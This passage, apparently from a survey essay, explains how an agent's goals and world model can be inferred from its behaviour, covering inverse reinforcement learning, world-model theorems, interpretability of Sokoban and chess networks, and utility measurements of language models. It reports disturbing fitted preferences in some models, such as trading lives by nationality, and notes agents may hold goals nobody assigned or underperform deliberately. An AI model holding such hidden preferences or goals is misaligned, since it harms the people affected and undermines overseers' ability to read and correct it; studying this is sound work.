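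Q*(s, a) = max over policies π of Σₛ′ M^π(s, a, s′) · r(s′)

In the example with the rooms, the agent would store one row for walking straight on (1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0 visits to rooms 1, 2, 3 and the closet) and another for turning into the closet (1, 0.5, 0 and 0.25). With a reward of 8 in room 3 and nothing in the closet, the two policies are worth 2 and 0, so the agent walks straight on. When a reward of 100 appears in the closet, they are worth 2 and 25, so the agent turns, and it no longer matters that it never used to go there. Other agents of this type train on many random reward functions, in the hope that a user's reward function will resemble some of them.

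A realistic environment has too many states and policies to list in a table, so these agents compress the table. They describe each state by a list of learned features φ(s) and approximate a reward as a weighted sum of those features, r(s) ≈ w · φ(s). A new task then needs only a new set of weights w. This takes little computation, but it brings back the problem of limited capacity, because the agent can represent only the goals that its features can express.

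*Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) examines one consequence. The usual method picks the weights that give the smallest squared error over all states. Suppose 999 states are worth nothing and one is worth a great deal. If the features can't single out the valuable state, the fit can be good on average but badly wrong about that state. The states an agent visits under its new policy can also differ from those used for the fit. Either problem can lead the agent to choose a worse policy than others available to it.

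The agent also has to find out what the new reward is. According to *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026), most of these systems expect a prepared list of states and their rewards. Without one, the agent must discover the reward by trial and error. The paper proposes doing this with the policies the agent already has: it tries one, observes the reward, and uses the result to choose the next.

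These agents pass half of the replacement test. A user can change the goal and get competent behaviour almost at once, but the stored predictions assume a fixed environment, so locking a door would make them wrong, as it did for the simpler agent. An agent that plans with an explicit model can handle such changes better because it can look again and replan. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) found that replanning from new observations raised success in a maze from 77.1% to 91.0% with the same learned model.

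Zhang and colleagues tested their fast planner under changing conditions without retraining it. In three tasks the target moved or switched while the agent was acting, and in the fourth the doorway between two rooms kept moving. The planner succeeded in 73.8% of trials on average.

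## What behaviour reveals about an agent's model and goals

An agent that takes its reward function from a user has one part that everyone can read. With people, and with most trained systems, an observer sees only behaviour and has to infer the rest. The policy, the world model and the goal constrain one another, so an observer who knows two of them may be able to work out the third. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, distinguish three such inferences:

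| Known | Inferred | Usual name |
|---|---|---|
| World model and goal | Policy | Planning |
| World model and policy | Goal | Inverse reinforcement learning |
| Goal and policy | World model | Recovering a world model |

The second inference leaves a lot of ambiguity, even for an observer who knows exactly what the agent would do in every situation. The third can be almost exact, but only if the agent pursues many different goals on request.

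### Inferring goals

Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of finding an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) as a way to teach machines skills from demonstrations and to find out what an animal or other natural system is maximising. The observer assumes that the agent's policy is optimal and looks for a reward function that would make it optimal.

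Many reward functions always fit an agent's observed behaviour. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out that a zero reward fits any behaviour, because every policy is optimal when the reward is zero everywhere. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This rule excludes the zero reward, but it doesn't provide evidence that the agent has the reward function it selects.

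A less obvious ambiguity comes from *potentials*. Give every state s any number Φ(s). The notes *Inverse RL* define an extra reward for each step from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that this addition never changes which policy is best. Over a whole sequence of steps, the potential of each state after the first is added once and subtracted once, and the discounting makes the two cancel. Only the starting state's potential remains, and the agent can't change that.

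Suppose a chess program gets 1 for a win, with no discounting, and Φ is Shannon's count of material, set to zero when the game ends. The extra reward adds 9 points when the program captures a queen and subtracts its whole material lead on the last move. If it wins with an extra queen, its total is 9 − 9 + 1 = 1, the same as without the extra reward. Nobody could tell from its games whether it gets a reward for capturing queens or only for winning.

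This ambiguity does little harm. An observer could pick the wrong potential, train a second agent on the resulting reward, and still get the right behaviour after the environment changed, provided the discount factor stayed the same. The 1999 paper also proved that, apart from rescaling, no other addition is safe in every environment.

Other wrong rewards fit the observed behaviour only because of the environment in which it was observed. A commuter crosses a bridge every morning to reach an office. A reward for crossing the bridge explains this as well as a reward for reaching the office. Closing the bridge would distinguish the two, because only a commuter who wants to reach the office would take the ferry. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse et al., 2022) works out all the changes to a reward function that preserve the best policies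 for a given task, and its framework explains why observers can reduce the ambiguity by combining behaviour from several tasks.

An observer can also learn more about an agent's goals if the agent acts somewhat randomly. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that even perfect information about optimal behaviour doesn't identify the reward, and show how to narrow it down when the agent gets a bonus for randomness. Sergey Levine's repaired agent, which could take a safe 10 or a gamble worth 5 on average, got such a bonus. At a temperature of 10, it gambled 37.8% of the time. An observer who knew the temperature could calculate that the safe action was worth 10 × ln(62.2/37.8) ≈ 5 more than the gamble. If the agent had always taken the safe action, the observer could have learned only that it was worth more.

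### Planners that get everything backwards

So far the observer has assumed that the agent is good at getting what it wants. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It describes a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner, which includes all the person's biases and turns reward functions into policies. The observer knows the environment and the complete policy π = p(R), and has to work out p and R.

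For any planner p there is a reversed planner, −p, which does with each reward function what p would do with its negative. It follows that

(−p)(−R) = p(R)

A chess champion may want to win and choose excellent moves, or want to lose and be so bad at it that every move is the worst available for that purpose. Both champions would play identical chess. Closing a bridge made it possible to distinguish the two commuters, but no change of environment can distinguish the champions, because their policies agree in every situation.

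The obvious reply is that the second story is needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity as the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward function. By that measure the second story costs hardly anything extra, since it needs only two more minus signs. Three other absurd explanations are among the shortest of all:

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the person |
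|---|---|---|
| Follows π whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | Wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action π takes, 0 for others | Wants to do exactly what they do, and never errs |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action π takes, 0 for others | Hates everything they do, and always errs |

Each explanation needs a description of the policy and a line or two of code. A sensible explanation also has to contain enough information to generate the policy, along with which parts of the policy are mistakes. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of those people would include the size of each such error, which can't be determined from their choices alone.

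The result about minus signs is exact, but the claim that sensible explanations are longer than absurd ones is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with informal arguments, for example that cultures disagree about what counts as rational. Program length also depends on the programming language, and somebody could design a language in which the true explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that simple operations, like negating a function, have short programs. They also argue that counting running time as well as length wouldn't favour the sensible explanations, because the absurd ones run about as fast as the policy itself.

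A machine that got the sign of a person's reward function wrong, inferring −R instead of R, and pursued it competently would do the person as much harm as it could. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the problem of inferring rewards from behaviour to Hume's claim that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is" without a further premise.

### Assumptions that narrow down the goal

People infer one another's wishes all the time, and their inferences often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, meaning beliefs about likely goals and reasonable behaviour that don't come from observation alone.

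Engineers often assume that people choose well apart from random errors, so better actions are more likely. This assumption rules out the reversed planner but handles systematic errors badly. If somebody smokes every day but wishes they could quit, a program built on this assumption will infer that they want to smoke.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes a program that allows for particular errors, namely false beliefs and *hyperbolic discounting*. One version of hyperbolic discounting divides the value of a reward d days away by 1 + d, so $100 today beats $110 tomorrow (100 against 55), but $110 in 31 days beats $100 in 30 (3.44 against 3.23). A person who discounts like this makes plans but abandons them when the temptation is close. From the person's actions, the program calculates the probability of each of many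 combinations of preferences, beliefs, discount rates and noise.

In one example, the program is given a person's three trips across a small map, two to a donut shop and one to a vegetarian cafe. It infers a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the cafe, because someone who prefers the cafe but gives in to temptation could easily behave this way. If the program's model leaves out time inconsistency, it infers a preference for donuts and treats the cafe trip as noise. In another example, a person takes a long route to the cafe. They may be avoiding the donut shop, or they may have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed.

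Evans and colleagues then asked 120 people to explain similar paths. When the judges knew that the walker had accurate beliefs and had earlier seen the walker choose the cafe, they gave the highest ratings to explanations that involved giving in to temptation or avoiding it. This is decent evidence that the program makes the same assumptions as people, but it isn't independent evidence that those assumptions are true. The program can also detect only the errors on its list, and may mistake any other systematic error for a preference.

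### Inferring a world model

The doctor example illustrates the third inference. Suppose an observer knows that the doctor values a cure at 100 and drug A at 36, as in the original example. Drug B now works only in people with a certain gene, which the doctor cannot test for. The observer varies the share of patients who have the gene and tells the doctor each new share. If the doctor switches to drug B when the share reaches 60%, the doctor must think that drug B cures 60% of people with the gene, because 0.6 × 0.6 × 100 = 36.

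Lionel Levine describes how Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt turned this trick into a theorem. They proved that if an agent with a known utility function chooses well under enough different interventions, its choices determine an approximate causal model of everything relevant to its utility. This theorem covers single decisions that don't affect the environment. The 2025 theorem by Richens and colleagues covers agents that act over many steps, and has three main assumptions.

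- **The environment.** It has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities never change, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the agent observes the state fully.
- **The goals.** A tester can ask the agent to reach certain states or take certain actions now, at the next step or eventually. The tester can put up to n such goals in sequence, where n is the *depth*, and join sequences with "or".
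- **The agent.** It doesn't choose at random. For every goal up to depth n, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible, where δ is the failure rate.

The theorem requires nothing about how developers built or trained the agent.

### The either-or queries

The proof uses goals that amount to bets. Suppose a robot faces a stiff door that opens with probability 0.3 on each push. The tester gives the robot a choice of two ways to succeed. It can press a red button, then push the door ten times and have the door open at most r times, or it can press a blue button, then push ten times and have the door open more than r times. The robot can't influence how often the door opens, so it should press the button for the more likely result.

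| r | Chance of at most r openings | Chance of more than r | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Blue |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Blue |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Red |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Red |

A robot that always picks the better button switches from blue to red at r = 3. A tester who knew nothing about the door could infer from this that it opens with a probability between about 0.26 and 0.36. More pushes would narrow the range. By repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state, the tester recovers the whole transition function. The tester only needs to see the robot's first move and doesn't have to watch it push anything.

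A less reliable robot might switch a little too early or too late. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate P̂ of a transition probability P is at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition probability of 0.5, no failures and a depth of 51, the bound is √(0.5/50) = 0.1. If the agent achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate, the bound rises to 0.32, but increasing the depth to 501 brings it back to 0.1. So even an agent that usually fails must have learned a lot about its environment if it maintains that success rate on very long tasks.

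For rare events, the error bound can exceed the probability itself. When P is 0.01, the bound at depth 51 is 0.02, so the agent could treat the event as impossible and still satisfy the theorem. This gap matters if the rare event is an accident.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, and longer records produced agents that could handle deeper goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none satisfied the theorem's assumption for any useful δ. The procedure still recovered the transition function with a low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the goal depth n that the agents could handle increased. A low average failure rate was apparently enough for the procedure to work, at least in an environment this small.

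They also proved that the behaviour of agents competent only at immediate goals reveals nothing about the size of any transition probability. To open a door on the next step, an agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work. It would push if pushing worked 90% of the time and pulling 10%, and it would also push if pushing worked 30% of the time and pulling 20%. Longer tasks require the agent to compare combinations of events, and those comparisons depend on the actual probabilities.

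### Random, blind and uneven agents

In 2026 three papers relaxed the theorem's assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) allows agents to choose at random, provided that the failure rate is below 1/2. This limit is needed because a robot that tossed a coin between red and blue would always achieve at least half the best possible success rate, yet its choices would reveal nothing about its world model. The resulting bound is looser. For a probability of 0.5, no failures and a depth of 51, it is about 0.18 instead of 0.1.

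Cifuentes also showed that simpler queries can be enough when the agent doesn't randomise. For example, the robot might choose between the door opening once and the door staying shut twice in a row. If it prefers the single opening, its behaviour implies that the probability p of the door opening is at least 0.38, where p = (1 − p)².

The same paper extends the result for random policies to agents that can't fully observe their environment, even ones that observe nothing useful, which Cifuentes calls somewhat counterintuitive. A blind robot needs to get only the first button right. Because the goal has no deadline, it can then wander at random until it has pushed the door ten times, and it may succeed without ever detecting that it has. Cifuentes suspects that a penalty for slowness could make the result false.

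Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, seems to reach the opposite conclusion: when an agent can't see everything, good performance doesn't determine the hidden transition function, because different hidden dynamics can produce the same observations. But the two papers use different goals. Cifuentes's goals refer to the real state of the door, so whoever judges success must be able to see it, whereas Nayebi's refer only to what the agent observes. Nayebi's agent still needs a memory that separates histories with clearly different futures, but only where the tests depend on the difference.

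For fully observed environments, Nayebi requires only a low average failure over the test goals, instead of competence at every goal, and allows the agent to choose randomly. Suppose a bet offers two options, which succeed with probability 0.75 and 0.25. If the agent picks the worse option with probability w, its success rate falls below the best possible rate by a fraction 2w/3. An average loss of 2% on such bets therefore means that it picks the worse option at most 3% of the time. This result gives stronger support to the pattern in the 2025 experiment.

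Nayebi also identifies some counterfactuals that no amount of competence at these goals reveals. An observer might learn that drug A relieves 90% of patients and drug B cures 50%, but not whether a particular patient whom B failed to cure would have got relief from A. Such counterfactuals depend on how the results of the two drugs are related in the same patient, which the transition function doesn't specify.

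Real agents are good at some things and hopeless at others. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove that for a large class of imperfect agents, those that choose without randomness and look only at the current state and the goal, no failure rate below 1 holds at every depth. Some deep enough goal will always break it. They therefore examine one transition at a time, using goals whose best success rate depends on that transition alone. For failure rates below 1/2, their bound is

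|P̂ − P| ≤ 1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

For a probability of 0.5, no failures and n = 51, this is about 0.01, a tenth of the 2025 figure. With a failure rate of 10%, it is 0.04, and greater depth can't bring it below 0.03. The procedure takes the true transition probability as an input and checks the agent's answers against it. A tester can therefore use it to audit what an agent knows about, say, the checkout page of a shopping site, but not to discover facts the tester lacks.

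### Information without a separate part

The word "contain" in the title *General agents contain world models* is easy to misread. It means that an agent's policy determines a model, even if the agent doesn't store one as a separate part. Suppose a programmer stores the robot's policy as a long table with the right button for each goal. The number 0.3 appears nowhere in the table, but the row where the button changes from blue to red determines the door's probability to within about 0.1.

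The difference matters when something changes. If someone oils the hinge and the door now opens 60% of the time, the robot should switch buttons at r = 6 instead of r = 3. An engineer with a separate world model would change one number, but the programmer with the table has to correct three rows here, as well as the rows for every other goal that involves the door. The table therefore fails the replacement test even though it satisfies the theorem. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses one to plan. Evidence of planning has to come from examining the agent's internals.

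The theorem by Richens and colleagues reveals more about an agent's knowledge than Savage's does. A theorem like Savage's can assign beliefs and utilities to an agent that acts at random and has learned nothing. Richens and colleagues recover the environment's true probabilities, which anyone can check. If an agent is competent only according to its own mistaken model, the same procedure recovers that model.

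The theorem also requires the tester to supply the goals. Pressing red at r = 3 is evidence about the door only if the robot is trying to succeed. A robot trying to fail would press the wrong button every time. The assumption of competence rules this out. It therefore serves as a normative assumption, but one that a tester can partly check by counting successes. An agent that performs well on thousands of assigned goals may still have goals that nobody assigned, and the either-or queries give no information about them.

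### Inferring both at once

Usually an observer knows neither the agent's model nor its goal. Levine notes that without further assumptions, nobody can recover both from behaviour, even in principle. One reason is that different combinations of probability and utility can produce the same behaviour, as with the two umbrella walkers.

Economists can infer more from choices that involve money. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023), in *Recovering Utility*, study choices between bets that pay different amounts in different states of the world, and assume that people prefer a bet that pays more in every state. That assumption excludes the reversed planner. If an agent follows the standard form of expected utility theory, estimates of both its beliefs and its utility function get arbitrarily close to the truth with enough choices. Chambers and colleagues stress that a uniqueness theorem like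 Savage's doesn't guarantee this, because estimates can fit more and more choices without approaching the right answer. But the standard form assumes that money has the same utility in every state, an assumption that failed for the woman whose husband was ill.

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which opposite beliefs and goals lead to the same action, so observing the action reveals neither. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house. Only one pair of cards would let Bob beat her, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and trust the odds. Or she may be in love with Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and believe from his confidence that he has the cards.

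Watching Alice play another hand in which she knew Bob's cards would probably settle the question, assuming she tries to get what she wants. Reading her algorithm might settle it too. One possible algorithm estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 0.5. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 0.5. But reading the algorithm works only if the variable labelled "chance of winning" really holds her chance of winning, and nobody has labelled the variables in a brain or a trained network.

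## What has been found inside trained networks

Nobody labels a network's variables during training, but researchers can try to work out afterwards what they represent. A network turns its input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called *activations*, using *weights* set during training. Anyone with a copy of the network can read all of these numbers, but it is much harder to tell what a particular number stands for and whether the output depends on it.

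### Probes and interventions

A *probe* is a simple model trained to predict something from a network's activations. A good prediction shows that the activations contain the information, but the network may never use it. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) give an example from a puzzle game in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. One of their probes predicted which way the player would walk from each square, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 72%. But when they edited the activations to change the probe's prediction, the player's action changed to match only 7% of the time. A probe for the directions in which boxes would move scored 86%, and editing its prediction worked 49% of the time. The network apparently relies much more on its plan for the boxes.

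Editing activations in this way is a *causal intervention*. *Ablation* sets some activations to zero. *Activation patching* replaces them with the activations the network computed for a slightly different input, and *steering* adds a fixed pattern of numbers to them. If the output then changes as expected, those activations affect it.

To show that a network's knowledge and goals are separate, researchers would have to find both and then show that the activations and weights pass the replacement test. Altering the part that ranks results should leave the network's predictions unchanged. Altering a prediction, for example by making the network treat an open door as locked, should lead it to take another route to the same goal.

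### A plan inside a Sokoban network

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target. The player can't pull, so pushing a box into the wrong corner makes the level unsolvable. The network in these studies earned 1 point for putting a box on a target and 10 for finishing the level, and lost 1 point for taking a box off a target and 0.1 for every step. Its training was model-free, but it behaves like a planner. Six extra rounds of computation before the first move raise its success rate by 4.7%, and the box probe can predict movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy.

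Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that they could read the plan without a probe. The network's memory consists of 96 *channels*, each a grid with one number for every square of the board. In 59 of them, the numbers stand for planned moves. For example, a high number in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. The other 37 channels hold things like the next action and the target positions, and some have no clear meaning. The researchers erased a group of channels' values from the previous step, so that the network had to recompute them from the current board.

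| Channels erased | Drop in solve rate |
|---|---|
| All 59 plan channels | 57.6% |
| 37 plan channels, picked at random | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

The plan channels matter more even when compared with an equal number of other channels. Editing the box-movement channels also changed the agent's next action 86% of the time.

The network builds its plan with *kernels*, small grids of weights that update each square from its neighbours. Suppose a box is on the first square of a corridor and the target is on the fourth. The network starts by raising the "right" channel near the box and near the target. One kernel then extends the path forwards from the box, because a box that goes right from the first square arrives on the second. Another extends it backwards from the target, because a box that reaches the third square from the left must have gone right from the second. The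 two segments meet to form a route, and other kernels handle turns.

These kernels encode how each push changes a box's position, which is part of a transition function. Walls put negative numbers into the plan channels. The same kernels carry those numbers back along the path, which erases the last few steps and lets another route emerge. If two routes are equally good, the channels suppress each other until only one remains.

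Targets and obstacles therefore raise or lower the same numbers, even though targets matter because of the reward and obstacles matter because of how the world works. Taufeeque and colleagues compare these numbers to the action values Q(s, a) of a model-free agent. A low number for "right" could mean that a wall blocks the way or that no target lies in that direction. The network also records the targets' positions in other channels, so the mixing is incomplete.

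These values don't include the penalty for each step. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1, so a long route should have a lower value than a short one, but the numbers in the plan channels don't fall with distance. The network usually takes the shorter route because the kernels extend each path by only a few squares at a time, so a short path connects first. The researchers used this knowledge to make the agent take the longer of two routes. An engineer who searched the network's values for its preference for shorter routes would find nothing, because that preference comes from the timing of the planner.

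In some respects the network passes the replacement test. Moving a target changes the plan but not the weights, because the target's location is part of the input. The researchers also multiplied the kernels by 1.4, which kept longer paths stable, and the agent solved a level on a 40 × 40 board although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. This let the plans reach further without changing their goal. Giving the network a different kind of goal, such as keeping boxes off the targets, would be harder because it would require changing the weights that turn a target into positive numbers, and probably those that end a path there.

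The researchers call the network an inner optimiser because it pursues a learned goal by internal planning. The earlier study by Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a number representing the value of each whole plan but did not find one. The two results are compatible if the network compares moves square by square and never scores complete plans. The researchers also found the kernels and the competition between routes in four other networks they trained independently.

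### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

Leela normally uses its network to guide a search, as AlphaZero does, but researchers have mostly studied the network alone. The network takes a position and returns a probability for each move in a single pass. It has 15 layers and keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, which makes it easier to see where it stores information about a move.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) selected about 22,500 puzzles that the chess network Leela solves and a weaker network doesn't. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If Leela only recognised promising patterns, h4 would have no special importance when it chose the knight move. The researchers tested this prediction in three ways.

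- **Patching.** They made a small change to each position, such as removing a piece, and copied activations from the changed position into the original, one square at a time. In layer 10, copying the square of the player's second move (h4 in the example) cut the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average. That is like a fall in probability from 50% to 13%. Apart from the changed square and the first move's own square, the most important other square had an average effect of 0.55.
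- **Ablation.** One component in a later layer often carries information from the square of the second move to the square of the first. Setting a single number in it to zero, out of about 1.5 million of the same type, cut the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles.
- **Probing.** A probe predicted the player's second move with 92% accuracy.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found weaker signs of the player's third and fourth moves, and also found that Leela can represent two alternative lines of play. Disrupting the squares that matter to one line often made Leela choose the other. All this is good evidence that a network can learn to predict the consequences of its moves without an explicit search, at least in sharp tactical positions.

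### Solutions that the last layers discard

Leela sometimes finds the right move but plays a different one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would choose if its computation stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, it would have played the winning move if stopped at a middle layer, but it chose a different move by the final layer. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, repeated the tests by Jenner and colleagues, and found that the look-ahead still worked. A probe could predict the player's second move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles, and interventions on the same squares still affected the probability of the correct first move.

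In 87.3% of the puzzles with forgotten solutions, the winning line involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3% Leela played a quiet move instead. In 97.0% of the puzzles, Leela's estimated chance of winning was higher after the correct move than after the move it played. This comparison slightly favours the value estimate, which is made one move later, when there is less left to calculate.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe play. They used the scoring terms of an older chess program to measure how much each layer's choices improved factors such as the safety of the player's own king, and found that later layers gave more weight to safety. They then steered the network away from safe play. The best setting reduced the weight it gave to the opponent's threats and recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the steered network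 solved 519 that it had previously missed and failed 129 that it had previously solved. It also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so steering does more than recover discarded solutions.

Leela's safe play looks more like a habit that usually helps it win than a preference for safety over victory, although somebody could infer such a preference from these games. The network learns to imitate the results of a search, and in these positions the search would have devoted an average of 93.1% of its effort to the correct move. The final layer, where much of the overruling happens, also raises the network's rating in ordinary games from 1670 to 2268.

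The same network can therefore contain both a correct prediction and a tendency to act against it. Steering changed the tendency without retraining, so the two are at least partly separable. But a tendency towards safe moves is not a utility function, and Leela's predictions and habits all come from training on the same goal. The causal experiments used only one network and tested whether its habits could be changed. None of the experiments tested whether it could pursue a different goal, such as losing all its pieces.

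### Reading a reward from preference training

Language models seem to offer a neater separation, because developers usually train them in stages. A model first learns to predict text. Developers then train it to give answers people prefer, while penalising it for drifting too far from the original model. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the ideal result as an agent that weighs expected utility against departures from a default policy.

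Let π₀(y | x) be the original model's probability of answer y to prompt x, π(y | x) the new model's probability, and r(x, y) the reward for the answer. For each prompt, training tries to maximise

J(π) = Σ_y π(y | x) · r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where β sets the size of the penalty. Writing out the KL divergence puts both terms into one sum:

J(π) = −β · Σ_y π(y | x) · log [ π(y | x) / (π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)) ]

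The expression π₀ · exp(r/β) doesn't add up to 1 over all the answers. Call its total Z(x), and divide by it to get a proper distribution, π\*. The objective is then

J(π) = β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π\*)

Training can't affect the first term, and the second is best when the divergence is zero. So the ideal new model is

π\*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

This is the formula for conditioning on success, with answers in place of trajectories. Solving it for the reward gives

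r(x, y) = β · log [ π\*(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ] + β · log Z(x)

Suppose a user asks whether antibiotics cure colds. The original model gives a vague answer with probability 0.8 and a plain "no" with probability 0.2. The vague answer has a reward of 0, the "no" has a reward of 1.39, and β is 1. Since exp(1.39) is about 4, the odds of "no" rise fourfold, and the new model gives each answer half the time. The log ratios of new to original probability are ln(0.5/0.8) = −0.47 for the vague answer and ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.92 for the "no". They differ by 1.39, as the rewards do. Adding 10 to both rewards would change neither model, so the log ratios determine the rewards only up to a constant for each prompt.

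Splitting a real model into the original model and the log ratio doesn't separate its knowledge from its goal. Training stops before it reaches the ideal result, and it covers few of the prompts that users will send. On other prompts, the ratio reflects how the network happened to generalise. Almost any pair of models has such a ratio, so being able to calculate it doesn't show that the new model is pursuing the reward it implies.

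The ratio also responds to new facts. If further training teaches a model that regulators have withdrawn a drug, the model will recommend the drug less often, and the log ratio will fall just as it would if the model had been penalized for recommending it. Even an ideal ratio gives the reward for an answer, which is closer to an action value than to a utility for an outcome. For example, people may reward the plain "no" because it is true, because it could prevent harm, or because they like short answers. The ratio also misses some goals, because the original model had already learned to imitate people who had goals.

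### Utility functions fitted to choices

Another approach treats the model as an economist would treat a consumer. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which they preferred. There were 500 outcomes in all. The researchers assumed that each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and some random variation σ²(x), so that

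P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1 and 0 and each variance is 0.5, the model should pick x about 84% of the time.

Larger models fitted this description better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a preference cycle. Larger models' utilities for gambles were also closer to the expected utility of the prizes, even when a model had to supply the probabilities itself. For example, a model's utility for a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly the average of its utilities for the individual candidates. This suggests that the models combine predictions with preferences roughly as expected utility theory describes. Some preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

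Probes could also predict the utilities from the models' activations, and did so better in larger models. As in Sokoban, this shows that the activations contain the information, but not that they determine the model's choices or are separate from its knowledge of the outcomes.

The measurements are less stable than they first appeared. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five models to make similar choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. The broad order of 50 outcomes hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, but 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. Exchange rates, meaning how much of one outcome is worth as much as another, also varied. For the median pair, the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing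 AI self-modification above preventing a death in six of seven world regions when it was writing a school essay, but in none of them when it had no task.

These changes could mean that a model's preferences depend on its task, or that the model predicts what a school essay or a Reddit post would say while its own preferences, if it has any, stay the same. Trhlik and colleagues do not resolve which. Either way, a utility function measured in one context does not reliably predict choices in another.

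*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether models work harder for outcomes with higher fitted utilities. For seven models, the utilities predicted new choices with 94.4% accuracy. The researchers then asked the models to write essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and told them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the work won a competition. Other models judged pairs of results without knowing what the writers had been promised.

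| Difference between the two prompts | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| A preferred outcome, rather than a dispreferred one | 51.2% |
| A plea for effort, rather than none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, rather than "skilled" | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome, rather than no outcome | 40.5% |

A plea for effort improved the models' work, so they could do better, but the offer of a preferred outcome made no detectable difference. Perhaps the models did not expect the sponsor to deliver it, in which case the failure would lie in their predictions rather than their goals. Harmful outcomes did make the work worse, so the models were not ignoring the offers entirely, though that effect may come from safety training. The result doesn't show that language models lack goals, but it does show that a utility function can predict one kind of choice very well and have no visible influence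 on other behaviour.

Models can be inconsistent about other people's preferences too. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a description of a traveller or tenant and asked for judgements in dollars. Suppose a model estimates that a traveller would pay $300 for one flight and $250 for another, and both cost $200. To be consistent, it should also estimate that the second flight must become $50 cheaper before the traveller would be indifferent between them. The models' answers to the two kinds of question disagreed persistently, and no single utility function could reproduce them. This suggests that the answers did not come from one stored list of values, though they are predictions about a described person and so are not direct evidence about the models' own goals.

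### Whether choices match stated probabilities

Researchers have had more success with beliefs. Yamin and colleagues asked models for the probability that a patient had a disease and, in a separate conversation, for a medical decision, to find out whether the stated probability could be the belief behind the decision, whatever the model's utility function. If so, choices should shift towards actions that are better if the patient is ill as the stated probability rises. The choice should also not help predict who is ill once the stated probability is known.

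Suppose a model gives 100 patients the same 30% chance of disease but orders tests mainly for those who turn out to have it. Its decisions must then use information that the 30% estimate leaves out. The tested models showed discrepancies of this kind, but they were small in the strongest models. But the method can't identify a model's exact belief. A model that always exaggerated the danger could pass both tests as long as it still ranked the patients in the same order of risk.

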